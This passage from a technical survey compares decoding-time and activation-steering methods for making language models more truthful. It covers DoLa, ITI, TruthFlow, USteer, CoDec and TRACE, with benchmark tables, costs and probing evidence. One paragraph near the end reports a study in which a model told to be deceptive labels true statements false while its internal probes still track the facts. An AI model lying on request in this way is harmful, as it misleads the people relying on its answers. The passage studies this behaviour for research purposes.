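| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.6 | 43.1 | 54.9 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 52.8 | 47.4 | 54.1 |
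| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.0 | 49.3 | 61.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 | 76.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 58.3 | 61.5 | 73.4 |

TruthFlow improves all six models, though two of them by less than three points. ITI makes four of them worse, and its largest gain is about three points. Some of the errors TruthFlow corrects are the kind that steering is meant to fix. When asked which US state produces the most peaches, Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally outputs Georgia, which is known as the Peach State. With TruthFlow, it outputs the correct answer, California.

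It is harder to tell whether the gains come from treating each question separately. When Wang and colleagues left out step 3, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.2, almost the same as with greedy decoding, but they also lowered the steering strength from 4.3 to 1.0. Gemma-2-9B-it scored 64.7 without step 3 at an unchanged strength, so the unfiltered corrections gave 6 of the 15 points. The natural control would be to add one fixed vector, the average of all the training differences, at the same layer with a tuned strength. ITI can't serve as this control because it acts on individual heads. Without the control, TruthFlow shows that a better correction is possible, but not that the correction has to vary with the question.

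### Steering towards confidence

All these methods learn from labelled answers. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces USteer, a method that doesn't need them. It uses the model's own confidence to calculate a new direction at every token.

At a few of the upper layers, USteer reads an early prediction through the output head and finds the most likely token. It then measures how closely the layer's vector lines up with that token's row in the output matrix:

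g(z) = (w · z)² / |z|²

Here z is the running vector after the model's usual rescaling, and w is the row for the most likely token. The score is high when the vector points almost straight along w. USteer finds the direction in which a small change to the unscaled vector x would raise g fastest, and takes one step that way:

new x = x + α × ∇g / |∇g|

The division makes every step the same length, α. The layers above then continue from the altered vector.

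This calculation uses no information about truth, so if an upper layer favors Seattle, USteer strengthens Seattle. It can correct an answer only when a steered layer already favors a better token than the one the model would have chosen, or when the change causes the remaining layers to produce a different result. This is nearly the opposite of DoLa, which penalizes tokens to which an earlier layer already assigns high probability.

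The method relies on confident answers being right more often. Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a correct answer has a higher score than an incorrect one, where chance is 50%. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the GSM8K math problems, the figure was 65% to 75% in the top three layers. On StrategyQA it was only 51% to 52%, so confidence is unlikely to explain why that model gained most there with USteer, from 58.5% to 63.3%.

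Chance may explain much of the StrategyQA gain, which amounts to 11 more correct answers on 229 questions. Liu and colleagues give a margin of error of about six points on each score and acknowledge that their results with greedy decoding are too uncertain to establish a difference between methods. The evidence is firmer on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with 1,221 questions. They sampled answers to it five times at each of several temperatures, and USteer was ahead every time. At a temperature of 0.2, the average rose from 50.4% to 53.6%. Steering also made the model choose its top token more often, as a lower temperature would, but this cannot account for the gain, because ordinary greedy decoding, which always chooses the top token, scored only 50.9%.

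Across all four of their reasoning tests, the same small model changed by these amounts compared with greedy decoding, in percentage points:

| Questions | USteer | ITI | TruthX | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| Least confident 5% | +14.4 | +9.8 | +9.8 | +8.5 |

All four methods help most where the model is least confident. This is partly expected, because if most of those answers are wrong, changing them can correct more answers than it can spoil. USteer's lead in the second row is still consistent with its design.

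Liu and colleagues warn that USteer may reinforce errors the model is already confident about. Popular misconceptions are often errors of this kind, but the researchers did not test USteer on TruthfulQA. The steering strength also needs tuning. On both datasets where they varied it, accuracy rose and then fell as it increased, as with ITI. On the much larger Qwen-3-32B, USteer gained less than half a point on three of the four tests and nothing on the other.

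## Where each method acts and what it costs to run

DoLa changes the scores at the end of the model's computation, while ITI changes the activations partway through. The two operations are still closely related. *Steering off Course* (2025) classes DoLa as a form of steering, and some algebra shows why.

### One notation for both

Let h_N be the running vector after the final layer and h_M the one after the premature layer. Before the output head, the model rescales the vector, written here as n(h). The head has one row of numbers, w_x, for each token x, and the token's logit is w_x · n(h). Its log-probability is the logit minus log Z, where Z is the sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary. DoLa's score for a token above the plausibility threshold is therefore:

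log p_N(x) − log p_M(x) = w_x · [n(h_N) − n(h_M)] − (log Z_N − log Z_M)

The last bracket is the same for every token in the vocabulary, so it doesn't change the ranking or the softmax. DoLa in effect applies the output head to a single vector, d = n(h_N) − n(h_M), which is recomputed at each decoding step.

The version with a contrast strength β gives w_x · [n(h_N) + βd], again up to a constant. This is literally steering, because it adds a vector to the final state just before the output head. DoLa's own formula keeps only d. A separate amateur model doesn't fit this form, because it has its own output head and often a running vector of a different length.

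The rescaling can make d differ from what the later layers added. If those layers tripled the vector, they would have added a great deal, but n(h_N) and n(h_M) would be identical and d would be zero. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the residual stream as a sum of contributions from each layer, and the step from there to the logits as approximately linear. It is only approximately linear because of the rescaling. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removes the rescaling from GPT-2 models, and in those models directions in the residual stream map linearly to logits.

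Hugging Face's code does not rescale the earlier vector, so its d is n(h_N) − h_M. When h_M is small, d is close to n(h_N), so the contrast has little effect.

ITI adds this vector to the residual stream at layer ℓ:

v_ℓ = α Σ_k σ_k Q_k θ_k

Unlike d, it is the same at every token. Its effect is not, because the rest of the model still has to run. Writing F for all the remaining computation, and considering one steered layer, the change in a token's logit is:

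w_x · [n(F(u_ℓ + v_ℓ)) − n(F(u_ℓ))]

To illustrate the difference, suppose the running vector has two numbers, which the output head uses directly as the logits for Seattle and Olympia. The two prompts are "The capital of Washington State is" and "The largest city in Washington State is". For steering, suppose also that we can ignore the rescaling and that one feed-forward step remains. If the second number is above 3, this step adds three times the excess over 3 to that number. Otherwise it does nothing. The steering vector is (1, 1).

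| Prompt | Earlier state | Final state | DoLa's d | Final state with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | (5, 0) | (4, 3) | (−1, 3) | (5, 7) |
| Largest city | (4, 3) | (5, 0) | (1, −3) | (6, 1) |

Ordinary decoding chooses Seattle both times, which is wrong for the capital. DoLa chooses Olympia for the capital and Seattle for the largest city, because d differs between the prompts. The steering vector raises both cities' numbers equally, so adding it at the end would not change the choice. Added earlier, it raises Olympia's number from 3 to 4 for the capital, the feed-forward step adds another 3, and Olympia wins. For the largest city, it raises Olympia's number only from 0 to 1, the feed-forward step stays inactive, and Seattle remains ahead. Both methods work with these numbers, but the layers of a real model could just as easily turn a fixed vector into an error.

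### What each change can reach

When a transformer generates text, it stores some results of its attention steps for every token in a key-value cache and reuses them when processing later tokens. For any given text, the cache under DoLa is identical to the unmodified model's. DoLa can therefore influence later tokens only through the tokens it has already chosen, and it has no effect when the contrast picks the token the model would have picked anyway.

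ITI changes the cached values in every layer above the first steered one. Later tokens attend to these values, so steering can affect the next sentence even if it doesn't change the current token. A server therefore can't safely reuse a cache from an unsteered run in a steered one, even if the prompt is the same.

DoLa and ITI also depend on context in different ways. DoLa computes its correction entirely from how the current state changes between two layers, without a fixed representation of truth. ITI always shifts activations in the same direction, unlike TruthFlow or USteer, so any adaptation to the question must come from the later layers.

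The plausibility threshold limits DoLa but not ITI. In the example, Olympia has only 0.007 times Seattle's probability after the second prompt, so DoLa could not have chosen Olympia even if it had been the right answer. ITI acts before the model computes its final probabilities, so it can in principle make any token the most probable, including a bad one.

### The case for leaving activations alone

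Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding*, argue that steering is unreliable because changing activations interferes with the model's reasoning, whereas changing the output distribution leaves the model unchanged. Their method, CoDec, reads the activations but alters only the choice of token.

CoDec first needs a classifier that estimates whether an answer is right. To train it, Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang sample four answers to each training question from the model itself, label them with the help of GPT-4, and fit a single linear layer to the last layer's activations, averaged over the answer. Decoding then works as follows:

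1. Take the seven most probable next tokens.
2. Feed each one into the model and read the activation it produces.
3. Score each token as 0.3 times its probability plus 0.7 times the classifier's confidence, and choose the highest.
4. When the answer is complete, keep it only if the classifier has more confidence in it than in the ordinary greedy answer.

Asked where the Pilgrims first landed, for example, CoDec picks Provincetown over the more famous Plymouth. Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang compare it with ITI and with Representation Engineering (RepE), which finds directions from pairs of contrasting instructions and adds them to whole layers. Natural Questions, in the table below, consists of real Google queries. The TruthfulQA rows give True\*Info and the others accuracy:

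| Model | Test | Greedy | ITI | RepE | CoDec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TruthfulQA | 27.5 | 27.0 | 24.3 | 41.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 32.8 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | TruthfulQA | 25.0 | 28.4 | 23.2 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 73.7 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 74.5 |

ITI lost more than 12 points on TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, while CoDec never scored more than about a point below greedy decoding on any of the five datasets tested. The models generated the false answers used to find ITI's directions, and the labels were somewhat noisy. With human-written answers to TruthfulQA, ITI raised Llama-2-13B's score from 32.9 to 41.7 but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 47.7 to 32.3. CoDec raised them to 56.7 and 59.6, respectively, but made the models less informative.

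Li and colleagues found further evidence of side effects when they tested how well steered models predict ordinary web text. For Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, ITI raised the average loss per token from 2.63 to 3.36, so the model typically gave the actual next token about half as much probability as before.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of where each method acts, because Step 4 gives CoDec a fallback that ITI lacks. ITI might look much safer too if a program kept its answer only when a classifier scored it higher than the greedy one. CoDec is also only partly separate from the model's reasoning, because once it chooses a different token, the model reads that token and everything afterwards depends on it. Changing only the scores does not guarantee safety either, since DoLa pushed GPT-2 below chance on FACTOR.

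The main argument for changing activations is that only this can alter what the model computes before it chooses the token. For example, to name the capital of the state where Boeing was founded, the model may have to identify Washington before it can recall Olympia. If its middle layers instead identify Illinois, where Boeing later had its headquarters, its leading candidates could be Springfield and Chicago, and rescoring those two cannot produce Olympia. Changing the middle layers' activations could redirect the recall. However, ITI's vector contains nothing specific to Washington, so this example doesn't show that a general truthful direction makes such a correction.

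### Time per token

The most direct timings come from three tests, converted here to milliseconds per token:

| Method | Model and hardware | Ordinary decoding | With the method | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | LLaMA-7B, one V100 | 45.4 | 48.0 | 6% |
| DoLa | LLaMA-13B, two V100s | 77.3 | 83.1 | 8% |
| DoLa | LLaMA-65B, eight V100s | 321.6 | 324.9 | 1% |
| DoLa | Llama 3 family, A100 | 27.9 | 32.5 | 16% |
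| PruneCD | Llama 3 family, A100 | 27.9 | 29.7 | 6% |
| ITI | Llama-2-7B, A100 | 34.4 | 34.7 | 1% |
| CoDec | Llama-2-7B, A100 | 34.4 | 40.4 | 17% |

The V100 figures come from Chuang and colleagues, who generated 50 tokens for each TruthfulQA question, one question at a time. The Llama 3 figures come from *PruneCD*, and the Llama 2 figures from Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang. Because the hardware and software differ, only the percentages can be compared, and only roughly.

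DoLa's extra work is applying the output head to each candidate layer. The size of that head may explain why DoLa slows newer models more. LLaMA-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its head contains about 131 million weights. Applying it to eight candidate layers adds about 16% to the multiplications needed per token. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and applying its head to eight layers adds more than 50%. The measured slowdowns are smaller, probably because fixed software overheads took up much of the time in these tests. On a well-optimised server that handles many texts at once, DoLa's relative slowdown could be larger than any figure in the table.

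SLED uses all the layers, but Rashtchian and Juan report that decoding takes only about 4% longer than with DoLa. If Chuang and colleagues' figures for DoLa hold, SLED is 5 to 12% slower than ordinary decoding.

PruneCD needs a second prediction from a nearly complete model, yet it was faster than DoLa. It processes two copies of the text together, with one copy skipping the removed layers, so the processor can load each layer's weights once and use them for both. This works well for a single user, when the processor has spare capacity, but it should work less well on a busy server, where the second copy takes up space that another user's text could have used.

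ITI adds almost no computation because its vectors never change. The program adds one vector at each layer, however many heads ITI steers there. Li and colleagues point out that a developer can store these vectors in the model as bias terms, constants that a layer adds to its output. For LLaMA-7B, this takes at most 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about a quarter of a megabyte. The edited model then runs like any other, but it also steers the prompt, so its answers may differ from those of a program that adds the vectors only while generating.

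CoDec processes its seven candidates together and reuses the result for the one it chooses, which keeps the slowdown to 17%. But its final step also requires a greedy answer to every question, and a speed measured in tokens per second may not reflect the time needed to generate that second answer.

### The price of a second model

Contrastive decoding with a separate amateur costs more, and how much more depends on the amateur's size. *SH2* (2024), which introduces another decoding method, measures the cost on StrategyQA:

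| Decoding | Memory (GB) | Time per question (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, ordinary | 13.7 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA-7B with DoLa | 13.8 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA-13B with LLaMA-7B as amateur | 39.0 | 0.66 |

The comparison exaggerates the overhead of the subtraction, since the last row also has a larger expert. Chuang and colleagues found that LLaMA-13B alone needs about 25.5 GB, so the amateur accounts for roughly a third of the 39 GB. A smaller amateur would need much less memory. O'Brien and Lewis's amateur has 1.5 billion parameters, only about 2% as many as its 65-billion-parameter expert. Each model also needs its own key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text.

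The same arithmetic applies to ICD and to DHI, the variant from Guo and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter amateur roughly doubles the memory needed for weights when the expert is the same size, but adds only a tenth to that of a 70-billion-parameter expert. LoRA normally lets two models share most of their weights, but ICD can't do this in its main experiments because it fine-tunes the base version of Llama 2 and subtracts its predictions from those of the chat version. HICD needs no second set of weights, but it still computes a second prediction.

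The methods that use a single model need little extra memory. DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's peak memory use by about 150 MB, or 1%. PruneCD stores no extra weights, but its second copy of the text takes up memory. *PruneCD* warns that this could become noticeable when a server processes many texts at once.

### Access and software

The original contrastive decoding requires the least access. It needs only the token probabilities of two models with the same vocabulary, so the expert's weights could in principle stay private. ICD is similar but also requires the ability to fine-tune the amateur. DoLa and SLED need the intermediate vectors and the output head, PruneCD needs to skip layers, and ITI needs to read activations during preparation and change them afterwards. CoDec also needs to read activations, and Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang note that this rules out models such as GPT-4 that outsiders can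 use only through an online interface. The company that runs such a model could still apply any of these methods.

Even with access to a model's weights, a method's published code may not run on that model. DoLa's original code depends on a modified 2023 version of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. That version does not support the form of attention in Llama 3, so Sun had to rewrite the method. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had to update SLED's code before it would run on recent models.

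Hugging Face has moved DoLa out of its main Transformers library and into a community add-on. The add-on works with Transformers 4.56.0 or later, and users must allow the library to download and run its code. It does not support beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once, or models that have a separate encoder.

Companies that serve models to many users often rely on faster programs such as vLLM, which is also open source. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard vLLM doesn't let users read or change a model's internal states, which rules out most steering methods. The paper presents a plug-in that adds both abilities. Its steering component changes the output of chosen layers, and users can set the vector and strength separately for each request. The paper reports only a small slowdown, and by default the plug-in keeps vLLM's CUDA graphs, which are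 prerecorded sequences of operations that save time on the processor. The paper's examples include steering and hallucination detection but not contrastive decoding.

Steering software of this kind can slow a model far more than ITI's arithmetic alone would. *EasySteer* (2025) describes another system built on vLLM, which runs 5.5 to 11.4 times as fast as earlier steering frameworks but reaches only 71 to 84% of baseline throughput. Storing ITI in the model's biases avoids that loss, but the serving software must accept a bias at that point, where LLaMA models normally have none. Li and colleagues have released a version of Llama 2 edited in this way. But every user of such a model gets the same steering strength, whether or not the question calls for caution.

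## Do later layers carry more factual signal?

DoLa subtracts an earlier layer's prediction because its developers expect later layers to add facts. For this to make answers more accurate, four claims have to hold:

1. The output head gives a fair reading of what an earlier layer contains.
2. The final prediction is closer to the truth than the earlier readings.
3. The change from an earlier reading to the final one points towards the truth.
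4. Moving further in that direction improves the answer.

Each claim can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

### Can the output head read earlier layers?

Early exit relies on the output head producing meaningful readings from the running vector before the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these early readings carry little meaning. *PruneCD* illustrates how flat they are in DoLa with a question about who followed Arthur Balfour as British prime minister. The early reading's top 25 tokens all had logits below 0.3, and none were in the full model's top 25. Hugging Face's version of DoLa tends to produce logits this small because it skips the rescaling before the output head, so the software may account for some of the flatness.

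Whatever the cause, a flat reading doesn't show that a layer lacks the fact. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on each layer of the same model to tell true statements from false ones. For simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 of 32. A probe judges a finished statement, while the output head predicts the next token, so a layer can hold information that helps the probe but doesn't yet help the output head.

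A nearly uniform reading can still rank a few answers. For example, an early layer might give Olympia a probability of 0.0000080 and Seattle 0.0000078. The difference is too small to affect DoLa's subtraction much, but a method that only compares listed answers can use it.

### Is the final prediction closer to the truth?

Zhang, Juan and colleagues tested whether later layers carry more factual signal for SLED, using 200 true claims from FACTOR and three Llama 2 base models. They read a next-token prediction from every layer and measured its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the "real-world" distribution. The final layer's prediction was closer to that distribution than any earlier layer's.

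If the real-world distribution gives probability 1 to the next token of the true claim, the divergence is −log p for that token. In the earlier example, Olympia has probability 0.1 at layer 16 and 0.4 at the final layer, so the divergence falls from 2.30 to 0.92. Training minimizes this same quantity only at the final layer, so it would be surprising if an earlier layer did better.

Since the test uses only true sentences, it can't separate truth from fluency. The final layer probably also predicts FACTOR's false sentences better than earlier layers do, because those sentences differ from the true ones by only a few words. A more direct test would measure whether the model's preference for the true version over the false one grows in later layers.

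The result is also an average, whereas a correction matters only when the final layer is wrong. The final layer could do better than layer 16 on 95 questions out of 100 and worse on the other five, which may be the ones that need correcting. Popular myths are a likely case, because later layers could predict human text better by moving towards a misconception.

### Does the change point towards the truth?

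A prediction can get closer to the truth while a false answer gains even more. Suppose the two layers give these probabilities for the capital of Washington State:

| Token | Layer 16 | Final layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.05 | 0.60 | 12 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Other | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The final layer is much better than layer 16, since it makes Olympia six times as likely. But it also makes Seattle twelve times as likely, so DoLa ranks Seattle first. With O'Brien and Lewis's formula and β = 1, Olympia's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.20.

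*TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) presents cases in which the true answer leads at an earlier layer but loses that lead at a later one. The method works on questions that come with a list of possible answers. It runs the model on the question followed by each answer, and applies the final rescaling and output head at every layer. An answer's score at a layer is its mean log-probability per token. Comparing the scores across layers shows how the ranking of the answers changes with depth.

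For one TruthfulQA question, the true answer ranks first at every layer of Qwen3-14B except the last, where the model switches to the false answer "21 years old". Another question asks what personality people born in the Year of the Snake have. The true answer is that Chinese zodiac signs are not correlated with personality, and the false answers are stereotypes such as cunning or charming. All 15 models that Ranade tested get this question wrong at the final layer, though in most of them the true answer scores well at some earlier layer. TRACE recovers the true answer in 12 of the 15, using layers from 3 in Llama-3.3-70B to 31 in Qwen3-30B.

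However, an early lead for the true answer doesn't prove that the model knows it. In the Qwen3-14B example, the true answer already leads at layer 0, which has not processed the question, so the lead must start from the wording of the answers. Choosing examples because the final layer gets them wrong also favors the other layers, since none can do worse than the final layer on those examples.

### Three corrections

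A better test is whether a program can correct answers without knowing which ones are wrong. TRACE first checks how the answers' scores vary across the upper half of the model, leaving out the final layer. It subtracts each layer's mean score, so that only the differences between answers remain, and computes:

d = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

Each λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix built from these differences and measures how strongly the scores follow one independent pattern of preferences. d is 1 if all the layers show the same pattern, differing only in strength or sign, and 2 if there are two equally strong patterns. With only two possible answers, d is always 1.

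TRACE then chooses one of three corrections:

- **Sharpest layer:** If d is above 1.0015, TRACE looks for the layer that separates the top two answers most clearly relative to its entropy, and takes that layer's answer. It does so only if the final layer is uncertain and some layer in the upper half has a gap between its top two answers at least 2.7 times as large as the final layer's.
- **Blended score:** If d is lower, TRACE computes a second score for each answer by blending the final logits with those of earlier layers. It considers this blend only if its gap between the top two answers is larger than the final layer's. If the blend also raises the score of the model's current favorite, TRACE uses it. Otherwise, it moves away from the blend, using 2 × final − blend.
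- **Layer 0:** For six of the 15 models, a calculation from the weights suggests that blending would be unreliable. When d is low, TRACE instead uses layer 0's ranking if the final layer's best answer has a mean log-probability below −1 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37.

The expression 2 × final − blend is O'Brien and Lewis's formula with β = 1, applied to whole answers. TRACE therefore moves away from the earlier layers on some questions and towards them on others.

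With the same settings throughout, MC1 rose for every model on every benchmark, by an average of 12.3 points. The size of the gain depended heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Mean MC1 gain across 15 models |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 6.7 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 13.1 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 17.0 |

The HaluEval gains are hard to interpret. Each item has two answers, and on the summaries 13 of the 15 models scored below the 50% expected from guessing before correction. Even a correction that changed their answers at random would have raised those scores. Gemma-3-1B improved from 30.2% to 77.4%, but always choosing the answer it originally ranked lower would have given 69.8%. Phi-4-Reasoning rose from 26.0% to 56.0% using only the layer 0 correction. A ranking from layer 0 can't depend on the document being summarized, so this gain isn't evidence that the correction recovered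 knowledge.

TruthfulQA is more informative, and nearly all the improvement there comes from the sharpest-layer correction. Without it, the average gain across the three benchmarks drops by 2.1 points. HaluEval never uses this correction, so the whole loss is on TruthfulQA, where it is about 6.3 points. TRACE changes about 37 of every 100 TruthfulQA answers to get this improvement, so most of the changes must replace one wrong answer with another or cancel each other out. On balance, though, the chosen layer is right more often than the final one.

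That is evidence against a general rule that the change between layers favors the true answer. If the true answer ranks first at layer 31 but not at the final layer, subtracting layer 31's scores penalizes it further. But always relying on an intermediate layer doesn't work either. When Ranade applied the sharpest-layer correction to every question, including those with two answers, the average MC1 was 3.1 points lower than for the unmodified models.

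TRACE can only choose from supplied answers, so it cannot yet replace DoLa. Ranade tested it only on English multiple-choice questions. On average, it takes 2.27 times as long as ordinary scoring.

### Does going further help?

Even when later layers move the prediction in the right direction, the final layer may already have moved it far enough. Training can adjust how much each late layer contributes, so if a larger step in the same direction predicted text better on average, training would probably have produced it. A further step is therefore most likely to help where telling the truth differs from predicting text. SLED's test on FACTOR can't settle this because it compares only the model's existing layers, not a prediction beyond the last one.

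DoLa's gains on FACTOR suggest that extrapolating past the final layer sometimes helps. DeLTa's results give this less support, since validation rarely favored it. Ranade also points out that in DeLTa's experiments with Mistral-7B, DoLa scored 42.9 on True\*Info, compared with 53.8 for ordinary sampling.

### What steering assumes

ITI needs none of these four claims. It needs activations at some depth to differ between true and false answers, and the layers above to respond in a useful way when it changes them. This makes it important to distinguish three properties:

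- Truth is **linearly readable** at some point in the model if a linear probe can recover it from the activations there.
- The model **uses** that information if changing it changes the output.
- The model **expresses** it if the output head gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones.

Suppose the running vector has three numbers. The output head treats the first two as the logits for Seattle and Olympia and ignores the third, which is high when the answer should be Olympia. At a middle layer, the vector is (1, 1, 4). A probe can read the answer from the third number, but an early exit gives the two cities equal probabilities. If a later layer adds the third number to the second, the vector becomes (1, 5, 4) and the model outputs Olympia. If no later layer uses the third number, a probe can still read the answer from it, but raising it through steering doesn't change the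 output.

### Where truth is readable

Li and colleagues found that probes were most accurate on attention heads in the early to middle layers of LLaMA-7B. The best single-head probe, on the 18th head in layer 14 of 32, reached 83.3% accuracy, while probes on many other heads did no better than chance. A single probe trained on all the heads reached only 84.4%. The paper reports a 40-point gap between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers, but its figure of roughly 30% for those answers would make the gap nearer 50 points. Part of the gap exists because judging a finished answer is easier than writing one.

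This depth varies with the kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, simple facts became readable early, while arithmetic such as "37 + 15 = 52" became readable much later. So did statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five cities.

Early-layer probes for simple facts may not detect truth. Poulis and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. When they trained probes on statements like the one about Paris and France and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. The probes almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, as they would if they detected whether a city and a country belong together. By the middle layers,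 probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

A steering vector from an early layer could strengthen a familiar association instead of the truth. The truth direction can also change with the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. A direction learned from plain statements may therefore not suit a model that is answering a question.

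Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, avoid choosing a depth. They train a probe on the most informative head in each layer and average the probes' logits over the whole model. On three sets of true and false statements, they also recorded which single layer looked best in each of five training samples. The choice usually changed between samples, so the table gives the most frequent one:

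| Model | Layers | HaluEval2 | TrueFalse | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 28 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 19 | 19 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 35 | 44 | 45 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 40 | 39 | 36 | 18 |

The best layer varies between models and between datasets. In the least stable case, Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, each of the five samples gave a different layer, so the 4 in the table is only one of them. Averaging all the layers beat the best single layer in all 18 comparisons, by 0.55 to 5.15 AUROC points. In the nine comparisons that also tested each half of the model, which half did better varied, but averaging all the layers always beat both.

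Averaging signals across layers can improve accuracy even if the layers all hold the same facts, because averaging reduces noise. Guo, Wu and colleagues found that learning a separate weight for each layer changed AUROC by at most 0.72 points compared with the simple average, and concluded that the layers' signals largely overlap. HalluTracer can flag an answer as likely to be wrong before the model writes it, but it does not correct the answer.

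### From readable to expressed

ITI's comparison of directions suggested that a probe can find information about truth that the model doesn't use. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the model uses such information. They looked for individual activations that consistently raise the probability of the correct option in two-choice TruthfulQA questions and lower that of the incorrect one, then set those activations to zero.

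In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, silencing 37 neurons lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 43.3%, while silencing 37 random neurons made almost no difference. Accuracy on a two-choice version of TriviaQA also fell, from 70.2% to 62.4%. The effect varied a good deal. In OLMo-2-7B, silencing 655 neurons lowered the TruthfulQA score by only 1.4 points. Across the six models, most of these neurons were in the middle layers, with a second group in later layers.

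The experiment shows that some middle-layer activations affect whether a model picks the right answer. But the model scored 43.3% on two-choice questions after the change, and a model that had lost only its knowledge of the truth should score about 50%. The change may also have made it favor misconceptions or made it less able to reply with a valid letter. Li, Cao and colleagues selected the neurons using questions that the model already answered correctly, so the results are better evidence of what supports right answers than of what causes wrong ones.

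When a model is told to lie, the information that can be read from its activations differs clearly from what it outputs. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to label factual statements as true or false. On simple affirmative statements, telling it to be deceptive reduced its accuracy from 97% to 10%. Probes could still predict which label it would output, with accuracy peaking near layer 14. Long and colleagues suggest that the factual information survives and later layers change which token the model chooses.

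Their probes don't prove this. When a model reliably reverses its answers, a probe that predicts its output also predicts the truth once the labels are swapped. Training a probe under honest instructions and testing it under deceptive ones would better show whether it tracks the truth or the output. Lying on request may also work differently from repeating a myth.

These distinctions remove much of the apparent conflict between ITI and DoLa. ITI's probes show that truth can be read from the layers around the middle of LLaMA-7B, whereas DoLa depends on the probability each layer gives an answer when its hidden state is passed through the output head. The middle layers can contain enough information for a probe to identify a true answer before the later layers use that information to raise the probability of the right token. In that case, subtracting a middle layer's prediction doesn't remove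 the information ITI found there, because the information hasn't yet affected that prediction.

The distinctions do not resolve the conflict with TRACE, because TRACE reads earlier layers through the output head, as DoLa does. When the true answer ranks first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one, later layers have reversed a correct ranking. DoLa would need a way to detect these cases and leave the final prediction unchanged. ActLCD's trained policy attempts something similar by choosing when to apply the contrast, which may help explain why it did better than DoLa.

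## Head-to-head results on early open models

Several papers from 2023 to 2025 report results for contrastive decoding and activation steering in the same table, nearly always on TruthfulQA. The models are now several generations old, so these tables are mainly of historical interest. They shaped the view that one family of methods works better than the other, but some compare scores that came from different models or were calculated differently.

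### DoLa and ITI on LLaMA-7B

The first of these tables comes from Chuang and colleagues, who list both methods for LLaMA-7B:

| Decoding | MC1 | Truthful | Informative | True\*Info |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 25.6 | 30.4 | 96.3 | 26.9 |
| ITI | 25.9 | 49.1 | not given | 43.5 |
| DoLa | 32.2 | 42.1 | 98.3 | 40.8 |

ITI seems to generate better answers, while DoLa is better at ranking fixed ones. However, their True\*Info gains over their own baselines were similar, at 13.0 points for ITI and 13.9 for DoLa. The ITI figures match those Li and colleagues had already published, which used a baseline of 30.5, while DoLa's baseline was 26.9.

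Even that small difference may come from how the scores were calculated. Chuang and colleagues' baseline score of 26.9 is lower than 29.3, the product of the average truthfulness and informativeness scores in its row. It fits the usual method, which multiplies the two scores for each answer and then averages the products. That method gives a lower result because uninformative answers are usually truthful, so the two scores tend not to be high together. If Li and colleagues multiplied the averages instead, that would explain about two thirds of the gap between the baselines. Multiplying the averages would give DoLa 41.4, a gain of 12.1 points, and put ITI slightly ahead.

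The table also understates ITI's effect on MC1, because its ITI figures come from a test in which the method used only 5% of the questions. In a two-fold test, where ITI could learn from half of them, MC1 rose from 25.7 to 28.8, still below DoLa's score. True\*Info was slightly lower than in the 5% test, at 42.3.

Putting worked examples in the prompt is simpler than either method and scored higher on True\*Info. When Li and colleagues used 5% of the questions as examples, LLaMA-7B scored 49.5 on True\*Info and 32.5 on MC1. Adding ITI raised True\*Info to 51.4 and left MC1 unchanged.

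### Why contrastive decoding refused to answer

For the larger LLaMA models, Chuang and colleagues did not include ITI. They compared DoLa with the original contrastive decoding, using LLaMA-7B as the amateur. Refusals here are answers of "I have no comment":

| Model | Decoding | MC1 | Truthful | Informative | Refusals | True\*Info |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | Greedy | 28.3 | 38.8 | 93.6 | 6.7 | 32.4 |
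| 13B | Contrastive | 24.4 | 55.3 | 80.2 | 20.3 | 44.4 |
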